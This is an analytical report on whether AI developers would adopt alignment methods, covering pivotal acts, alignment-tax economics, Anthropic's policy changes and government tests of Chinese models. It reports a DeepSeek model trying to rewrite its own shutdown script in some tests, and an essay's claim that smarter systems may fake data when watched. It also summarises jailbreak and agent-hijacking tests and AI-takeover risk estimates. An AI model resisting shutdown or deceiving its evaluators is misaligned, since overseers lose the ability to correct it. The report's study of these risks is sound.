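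Christiano listed three ways in which aligned AI could reduce the risk. It could advance alignment research, which would give developers better and cheaper methods and so make holdouts rarer. It could convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI, which might persuade reluctant developers and help governments pass a law that makes all developers adopt alignment methods together. And it could use up "free energy", meaning opportunities such as easy profits or badly protected computers that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. That would limit the damage a holdout's system could do and so make universal adoption less necessary.

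For these efforts to end the acute risk period, the hazard rate has to fall quickly and keep falling. In the table, the chance of surviving twenty years is 87% if the rate halves every year, but only 51% if it halves every five years. When the rate halves every year, seven eighths of the total risk comes in the first three years, so later improvements can do little good.

The hazard rate also has to approach zero. If it levels off at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about one in three. Critics who make the deferral claim are in effect predicting that the rate will level off above zero. On their view, better research and defences may reduce the danger, but some of it will remain as long as some developers are free to build unaligned systems. Yudkowsky's argument about the spread of capability implies that the rate will even rise unless efforts to reduce it outpace that spread.

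Christiano did not expect the second of his own methods, demonstrating the risk, to settle matters. He wrote in the same essay that there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger until AI already posed a meaningful existential risk each year. Even with a consensus, he thought there was a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way, and COVID had lowered his confidence further. He also called "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy because it would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

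Christiano's reply therefore answers Yudkowsky better than it answers the deferral claim. It shows that a long series of partial improvements can be as good as one decisive act, but not that the improvements would come without coordination. Some of those Christiano had in mind, such as new policies, plainly involve it.

### Christiano's position in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and had become much more pessimistic about the near future. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the following year and 15% over the following three years. He stressed that these numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model. Taken literally, they imply that if the first year passes safely, the annual risk rises from 4% to about 6% in each of the next two.

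In November he gave higher figures. He said in a lecture, reported by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless development slowed.

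In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. So he takes automated alignment research seriously, and sees little else to rely on. The hope is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid progress that may follow once AI does the research. But this can work only if developers can slow down when they see their systems becoming dangerous, and he doubts that they can.

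Christiano's reason is that if a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it for safety's sake, somebody could steal the system or the techniques behind it and race ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until their security is good enough, which he expects to take months, possibly six to twelve. He acknowledged that few people share his view, but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

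This position has a good deal in common with the deferral claim. Christiano wants a step that other developers cannot easily undo, taken before the AI systems capable of solving alignment arrive. A thief who stole the leading company's algorithms and had no interest in safety would be a new holdout, created by that company's own research. Christiano still does not advocate pivotal acts. In September he wrote that developers "have a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation", and he listed better safeguards, openness about evidence of risk, and work towards shared standards. These are gradual measures of the kind he favoured in 2022. Mowshowitz remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

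### Whether pivotal acts avoid the problem

A pivotal act seems to avoid the deferral claim entirely, because it requires only one developer to succeed. Developers are free to ignore an alignment method, so its general adoption requires all of them to cooperate. An AI that destroyed or disabled every competitor's chips would constrain those competitors whether or not they agreed.

The difficulty with a pivotal act comes before it is performed, because the leading developer needs time to build a system powerful enough to perform it, align that system and prepare, and no competitor must release an unaligned AI in the meantime. Suppose that the leader has nine competitors and that each has an independent 5% chance of doing so before the leader is ready. The chance that none of them does is about 0.63, hardly better than the 0.60 for universal adoption among ten developers. The pivotal act has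 an advantage only afterwards, because it ends the exposure if it works, while developers that rely on adoption may face the same odds again with every new generation of AI.

The plan also requires restraint. The leader must not use its most powerful systems until they are aligned, even as competitors catch up. If several developers have such systems, they must not attempt incompatible acts at the same time. The leader must also use its power only for a limited purpose. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* criticises this last assumption. Many pivotal acts would involve a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. A company that could restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and Christiano thought states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He expected governments to respond strongly,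 and thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a company to take over in secret.

Governments that learned of the plan might seize the company or speed up their own projects, so the leader would have to reach an agreement with them or keep the plan secret. Christiano concluded that anyone who preferred this route to ordinary efforts to influence policy would need to be extremely confident about the details of politics. In *The Problem* (2025), Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and other MIRI colleagues themselves argue that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could prevent catastrophe.

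So the deferral claim also counts against pivotal acts, though for a different period. Automating alignment research leaves the other developers to be dealt with after the research succeeds, while a pivotal act depends on them not causing a catastrophe before it happens. A company could combine the two plans by having AI solve alignment and then using a well-aligned superintelligence to stop everyone else. That would answer Yudkowsky's worry about giving a dangerous task to a poorly aligned system, but the research would use up part of the company's lead. A company that was twelve months ahead and spent nine of them on alignment would have three months left to deal with its competitors.

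## Why developers would or would not adopt an alignment method

The acute risk period could end without a treaty or a pivotal act if every developer able to build dangerous AI chose to use an alignment method. Developers have one good reason to want such a method, since nobody wants an AI that disobeys them. Even a general planning a coup would want a system that followed his orders. Developers that decline will mostly do so because the method costs too much or they do not believe they need it.

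### The alignment tax and two responses to it

The alignment tax of a method is what a developer gives up by using it. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. At one extreme the tax is zero, so an aligned system works as well as an unaligned one and nobody has a reason to build the unaligned one. At the other, aligning a system makes it useless, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and none at all. The truth is probably somewhere in between, according to the entry.

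Christiano used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* quotes his explanation that it is the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He distinguished two responses, paying the tax and reducing it. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, people can persuade individual developers to pay it or help a group of them coordinate to do so. They can reduce it by advancing kinds of AI that are easy to align, or by making the kinds already in use easier to align. In a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape*, Rohin Shah noted that the talk put part of AI policy under paying the tax, because that work improves society's ability to pay.

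Persuasion has to work on each company separately unless a government steps in, while lowering the alignment tax also makes a method more appealing to companies that nobody has persuaded. Automated alignment research would mostly help by lowering the tax, because AI systems that had found one working method could then look for another with a lower tax. Delay may be the hardest part of the tax to reduce. If a method requires four months of testing and a company's lead is three months, the company will lose its lead however much money it saves elsewhere.

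### When a developer gains by adopting

A developer that cares only about its own interests will adopt a method if

C < Δp × L + G

where C is the full cost of the method, including delay, Δp is the reduction in the chance of a disaster, L is what the developer itself would lose in one, and G is any commercial gain from having a better-behaved product. Paying the tax means raising the right-hand side, and reducing it means lowering C.

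In a hypothetical case, an alignment method costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The developer would lose $100 billion in the disaster, so the method saves it an expected $1 billion. It would also gain $0.5 billion in sales. The developer declines the method because its total benefit of $1.5 billion is less than the cost. But if the rest of the world would lose $100 trillion, the same reduction is worth $1 trillion to everyone else, or 500 times what the method costs.

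Economists call such a difference an externality, a harm that falls on people who have no say in the decision. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists it as one of three reasons why companies may underspend on reducing large-scale risks. The second is competition, which rewards a company for putting its resources into getting ahead. The third is that people can see improvements in an AI's usefulness more easily than reductions in its danger. The report does not measure how much of the risk developers bear themselves.

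A developer acts on its own estimate of the danger. With the other numbers fixed, the developer in the example will adopt the method if it thinks doing so cuts the chance of disaster by more than 1.5 percentage points. Two companies with identical finances could therefore make opposite choices, and the one that sees less danger is less likely to adopt. If the cost fell to $0.4 billion, both would adopt, because the extra sales alone would cover it.

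### What liability or a rule would change

Liability law could raise L by making the developer pay for harm to others. In the example, the developer would adopt the method if its own loss rose above $150 billion. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If the company is worth $100 billion in total, the threat of a larger judgment would not change its incentives, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to order payment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool but thinks it is not enough on its own, because the incentives do not align.

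Compulsory insurance would partly solve this problem, because the developer would pay before any disaster. Suppose the developer had to insure against $100 billion of harm to others, at a premium equal to the expected loss. The method would then save it another $1 billion in premiums, bringing the total benefit to $2.5 billion, and the developer would adopt the method. No insurer could cover the full $100 trillion loss, but in this example covering $100 billion is enough to change the decision. However, the insurer would need a way to tell how dangerous each system was.

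A law could use fines to make developers adopt the method. Adopting would leave the developer $0.5 billion worse off, so if inspectors caught half of all violators, a fine of more than $1 billion would be enough. Requiring every developer to adopt the method might also reduce the tax. Suppose $1.5 billion of the $2 billion cost is sales lost to competitors that skip the method and release sooner. If the competitors had to use it too, the developer would keep those sales, and its cost would fall to $0.5 billion. It might lose its $0.5 billion in extra sales, because its product would no longer stand out, but the $1 billion in avoided losses would still exceed the remaining cost. A developer can therefore refuse to adopt a method alone and still sincerely support a law that makes everyone adopt it.

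### The case for a tax near zero

Optimists think most developers won't need such a push, because customers want AI that does as they ask. If G is greater than C, a company will adopt the method even if it thinks the danger is imaginary.

This has been true of much alignment work so far. Guest and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers have used it to make models write better summaries and refuse harmful requests. It also made GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, more useful and so probably more profitable. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2021 that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes". Those models were far weaker than today's, though, and some later methods have incurred a tax. The ten training methods that Claude agents found in August 2026 all made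 small models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions.

Fear of AI could also increase the commercial gain. If governments and customers refused to accept a system with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer would need convincing evidence of alignment to sell anything at all. G would then be the product's entire revenue, and a $2 billion method would look cheap. But this pressure would affect only developers that need to sell, and only if outsiders can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. A company could use its most powerful model privately for AI research without having to convince any customers that it was safe.

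### The Race to the Top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a responsible company can strengthen these incentives by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them to the rest of the industry. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can copy published safety techniques, and detailed public accounts of the risks help society oversee developers.

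Amodei describes recruitment more fully than the other forces that push AI companies to adopt responsible practices. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice, and he asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

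The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence for its strength is Amodei's own account, which gives no count of the cases and does not name the practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters. Recruits can also reward only practices they can see from outside the company. A developer that doesn't compete for the same people, such as a secret military programme, would face little of this pressure.

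Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence over others when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz is less persuaded, and argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence. If even the best practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, improving them does not justify a faster race to superintelligence, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place.

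### Whether customers pay for the right kind of alignment

The optimists also assume that the kind of alignment customers want would keep a superintelligence safe. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, an online essay, disputes this. Product alignment means that an AI does approximately what people ask, as far as anyone can observe. Superintelligence alignment means that things would still go well if the AI became vastly more capable than people. Companies have reason to prefer working on product alignment because it is close to what their staff already do, experiments quickly show whether it has succeeded, and it makes the product more useful right away.

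The essay argues that such experiments become unreliable when the system being studied is smarter than the experimenters. The system may know they are watching and fake the data, or produce results designed to persuade them.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One saw no evidence that current methods would fail to transfer, and suggested that each generation of AI might hold the principles it was taught more deeply than the last. Another pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse or redirect people when appropriate, which goes beyond making an obedient product. Neither side has tested its view on a superhuman system. Even if a method worked on such a system, developers would still have to want the parts of it that customers do not notice.

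Suppose the $2 billion method in the invented example has two parts. The first makes the AI follow instructions more reliably. It costs $0.4 billion, brings in all of the extra $0.5 billion in sales, and reduces the chance of disaster by 0.1 points. The second checks for hidden objectives that would become apparent only in a much more capable system. It costs $1.6 billion, brings in no sales, and reduces the chance of disaster by 0.9 points. The developer adopts the first part because its $0.6 billion benefit exceeds its cost. It leaves out the second, which would save it an expected $0.9 billion, less than the cost. The developer thus forgoes nine tenths of the possible reduction in risk, although it can truthfully say that it invests in alignment and that its customers are pleased.

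Today's companies have adopted a lot of alignment work that improves their products. This is good evidence that they would adopt the first part of such a method, but little evidence of whether they would adopt the second.

### The dangerous valley

Partial adoption could even be worse than none. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. Even a selfish developer keeps a very badly aligned system off the market, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. The developer releases a very well aligned system, and society is mostly safe. There is a range between these extremes where releasing the system is worth the risk to the developer but not to everyone else.

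Suppose a developer would make $10 billion from releasing a system and lose $100 billion in a disaster. It will release the system if it puts the chance of disaster below 10%. Suppose also that the world as a whole would gain $1 trillion from the system and lose $100 trillion in a disaster. The world then benefits only if the chance is below 1%. The valley, where release benefits the developer but harms the world, runs from 1% to 10%. If an alignment method cuts the chance from 20% to 5%, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have held back, and the world takes on an expected loss of $5 trillion for a gain of $1 trillion. A better method that cut the chance to 0.5% would make the release worthwhile for both the developer and the world.

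The argument depends on the developer knowing roughly how dangerous its system is and being willing to hold it back. A developer that wrongly estimated the original risk at 8% would have released the system anyway, so the method would simply make that release safer. The valley is therefore mainly a problem with fairly careful companies. Guest and colleagues add that the same reasoning applies before release, since a capable enough model could be dangerous during training.

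One proposed remedy is licensing, which would let a regulator block any release that posed more risk than society was willing to accept. In the example, the regulator would apply the 1% limit in place of the developer's 10%. Another proposal is a "Windfall Clause", under which developers would give away profits above some very high threshold. If the clause left the developer with $2 billion of its $10 billion, the developer would release the system only if the chance of disaster was below 2%, and most of the valley would disappear. Better security and limits on access to large computing clusters would reduce the number of developers able to make such decisions.

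### Faster progress as a side effect

The optimists' argument relies on alignment making AI more useful, but this can also make the next danger arrive sooner. A more useful model earns more money, which the developer can spend on training a more powerful successor, and the model can also help with the research. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem. Safety depends on how fast safeguards improve compared with dangerous capabilities, and some alignment work may speed up the capabilities more.

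Findings from alignment research can also make AI more capable by accident. Guest and colleagues cite researchers who increased the amount of text a model could handle at once, and who said they could not have done so without inspiration from work on how models function internally. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidents matter much overall, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. They remain confident that alignment work can be very beneficial if funders guard against these problems.

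The main obstacle to adoption is that developers may need a new method for each generation of AI. If a method increases sales and so brings the next generation forward, companies will have less time to develop and test its replacement. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes share a finding only with people working on safeguards, if it would also help to build dangerous systems. But the Race to the Top relies on companies publishing their techniques so that others can copy them. Restricting a method to trusted groups might slow dangerous research, but it would exclude the developers least likely to have a method of their own.

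### What Anthropic has been willing to pay

Anthropic's recent decisions give some evidence of how much a company unusually concerned about safety will give up for it. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the protections it would need at each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

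Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do. According to the new policy, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, according to a passage quoted by Futurism. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. The company now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and it would delay development only in narrower circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry.

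In terms of the adoption condition, Anthropic was saying that a pause by one company has a high C and a Δp that might be zero or even negative. This could well be correct, but every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause even if each would prefer that they all did. The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier policy had always allowed the company to revise it and included a specific warning that the company might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

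Nine months later Anthropic did slow down, though by much less. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

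The AI Futures Project modeled how much this delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities and got a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers that a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei was comparing the delay with his company's lead over its competitors, so the estimate does not contradict him. Anthropic could lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late, while barely changing the date at which someone builds a dangerous system.

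Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

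Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But this is weak evidence that the market rewards caution, because the rise may have had little to do with the delay. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, and Nolan notes that rumours of a major Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend.

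Lifland expects more from another step that Amodei announced. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic did this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

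## How far safety practices have spread between developers so far

Nobody yet has a method for aligning superhuman AI, so no developer has had the chance to adopt or refuse one. But developers have had several years to copy one another's more modest safety practices, such as publishing rules for dangerous capabilities, testing models before release and training them to refuse harmful requests. None of these practices solves alignment, but most take few resources, and a developer that skips them may well skip precautions that take more.

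### Who has published a safety framework

A frontier safety framework sets out which capabilities would make a company's AI dangerous, how the company will test for them and what protections it will apply if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models.

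By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published the safety frameworks they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices. The other six had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, two years after the summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on METR's list of signatories.

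DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will sort its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with existing models. If a model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish its weights once it passes a safety assessment. A stronger model also needs the approval of a new ethics committee with at least seven members. If a model matches the world's best, its remaining risks must also be sufficiently far below DeepSeek's red lines.

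Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the filters that protect the company's online service. Under its AI risk management policy, DeepSeek will therefore test models without those filters before publishing their weights, according to Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026). About a week before the policy appeared, the outside evaluator Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy also refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so DeepSeek drew at least some of its standards from Chinese institutions.

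The policy shows that a framework can spread to a company that never promised to write one. But DeepSeek's tiers depend on what its competitors have released. If another company published the weights of a more capable model, a DeepSeek model that had needed the committee's approval might then need only the basic assessment. Liu adds that we don't yet know whether companies will follow rules they set themselves, especially when safety conflicts with profit.

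Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from 2026. The leading American developers had all published frameworks, but by the summer of that year four had backed away from what was probably the most demanding promise in them, to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned theirs. Some of the four companies cited what competitors might do.

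### How outside reviewers grade the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66, and Mistral lowest, with 0.33.

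| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

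"Existential safety" is the area closest to alignment, covering a company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, its technical safety research, its support for outside research and its monitoring of its own systems. Even the best companies got only a D+. The gap between leaders and followers is widest in areas such as risk assessment, where the top three companies each got a C+ and four others failed.

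The grades do not suggest that followers are catching up. Of the eight companies the institute graded both times, only Meta improved, and four got worse. The comparison is not exact because the institute added two indicators in 2026, on major safety incidents and military use.

xAI shows how little a published framework can mean. It has one, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about whether to deploy the model. They also found problems higher up the table. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

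The Future of Life Institute's index partly measures how open a company is, so a company that tested its models carefully but told nobody would score badly. The institute sent every company a survey. The four that did not answer, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are also the four lowest ranked. Companies get credit on one indicator for taking part in the survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

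The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine models had results by the day of release, according to a Reuters report cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. The count also gives a minor release from 2021 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026, and it includes no American companies for comparison.

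### Tests of Chinese and American safeguards

Governments have tested some Chinese models themselves, so the results don't depend on what the companies disclose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with American models in July 2026. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

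CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, such as requests to write an attack program or evade a target's defences. This was true even when the testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. But GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten longer tasks in which it had to work as an agent and turn a known software flaw into a working attack, with no openly malicious purpose in the instructions. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American models.

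For these tests, CAISI ran the American models with the filters that ordinary users encounter, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without any filters that Z.ai might apply to its online service. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get from each company, because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 too, but it is less fair as a measure of how well the companies train their models. CAISI also points out that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its tendency to refuse, so testing with prompts alone gives a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse it.

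A second test, in July, covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released models, all with closed weights, had done before. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack. The evaluators had switched off the American models' filters to measure those models' full ability, so the test does not compare safeguards between countries.

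These results do not quite support the claim in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that Chinese safeguards are "consistently weak". The article calls for direct US action against China's AI developers, and cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most such requests. Z.ai appears to have adopted some of the American companies' safety practices, and the ones it adopted fit the economic argument about which practices spread.

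### Practices that help the customer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example of an alignment technique that spread without pressure from regulators. Developers adopted it because it made their chatbots better products. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Within a few years, developers in the United States, China and Europe, including some that had never published a safety framework, were training their chat models with RLHF or closely related techniques.

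GLM-5.2's results show a similar difference within a single model. CAISI also tested it for agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at an AI agent working for somebody else. None of 31 published attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. A year earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

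Hijacking an AI agent harms the customer using it, so a company that wants to sell agents has a reason to prevent it. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases mostly harm people who have never bought anything from Z.ai. This could explain why GLM-5.2 is better at resisting hijacking than at refusing to develop attacks or answer dangerous biology questions. Another possible explanation is that refusing to work on software flaws would annoy the many honest customers who need to fix them. One model is also a small sample, and GLM-5.2 does refuse openly malicious requests, even though this mostly protects people who aren't customers.

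### How far followers trail the leaders

A developer that is slow to adopt safety practices matters less if it is many years behind in capability. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei gave no calculation and runs one of these companies, but independent estimates of the Chinese lag are similar.

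CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in its evaluation of 1 May. To reach that figure, it used a statistical method from school testing, treating models as pupils and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI fitted ability scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then looked for when American models had reached V4's ability. V4 was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, then the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

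The measured lag depends on who chooses the benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on those questions. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, and cites other estimates of about seven months. GLM-5.2 came out about six months after the American model it matched overall and about four months after the one it matched in cyber capabilities.

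CAISI's trend for V4 covers only publicly released models. A company that keeps its best systems for internal use could be further ahead than the trend shows, and its competitors could also have better models they haven't released.

Published safety practices have taken longer to spread than capabilities. In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek was about eight months behind in capability, but its risk policy came out more than three years after Anthropic's first. Writing a risk policy is far easier than training a frontier model, so the delay probably had more to do with DeepSeek's motivation than with the difficulty of the work. An alignment method that spread as slowly would reach some developers years after they became able to build the systems it was meant for.

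### A norm that newcomers ignored

Voluntary restraint has broken down before, in synthetic media (realistic images, audio and video made by AI). A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum worked on getting organisations to recognise and reduce the harms of deepfakes. In *Assuming misaligned AI is a risk, is technical AI alignment enough*, they recall that this worked for a few years, with all the major organisations and most of the relevant research groups taking part. Then newcomers such as EleutherAI, an open research group, and Stability AI, an image-generation company, began supplying the capabilities the others had held back.

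There was plenty of demand for what the newcomers offered, and the contributor concedes that they may have had good reasons, since capabilities that can harm people can also help them. But the norm had also created an opening, because the more carefully the established organisations held back, the more a newcomer could gain by offering what they withheld. In the contributor's other field, online recommendation algorithms, even the major companies never joined such a norm.

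This is one participant's recollection, without dates or details of exactly what the organisations had agreed to do. The comparison with alignment is also imperfect, because developers in the synthetic media case kept a capability from the market, whereas a developer using a method with a low alignment tax could sell a product as capable as anyone else's. Newcomers would have a gap to fill only if the alignment tax were high. A group of responsible companies could also mistake agreement among themselves for agreement across the whole field, and discover the mistake only when a new developer appeared.

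### What the law now requires

Laws can bind developers that do not care about their reputation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said the July grades suggested that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. State laws are starting to provide one. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and adds annual independent audits from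 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

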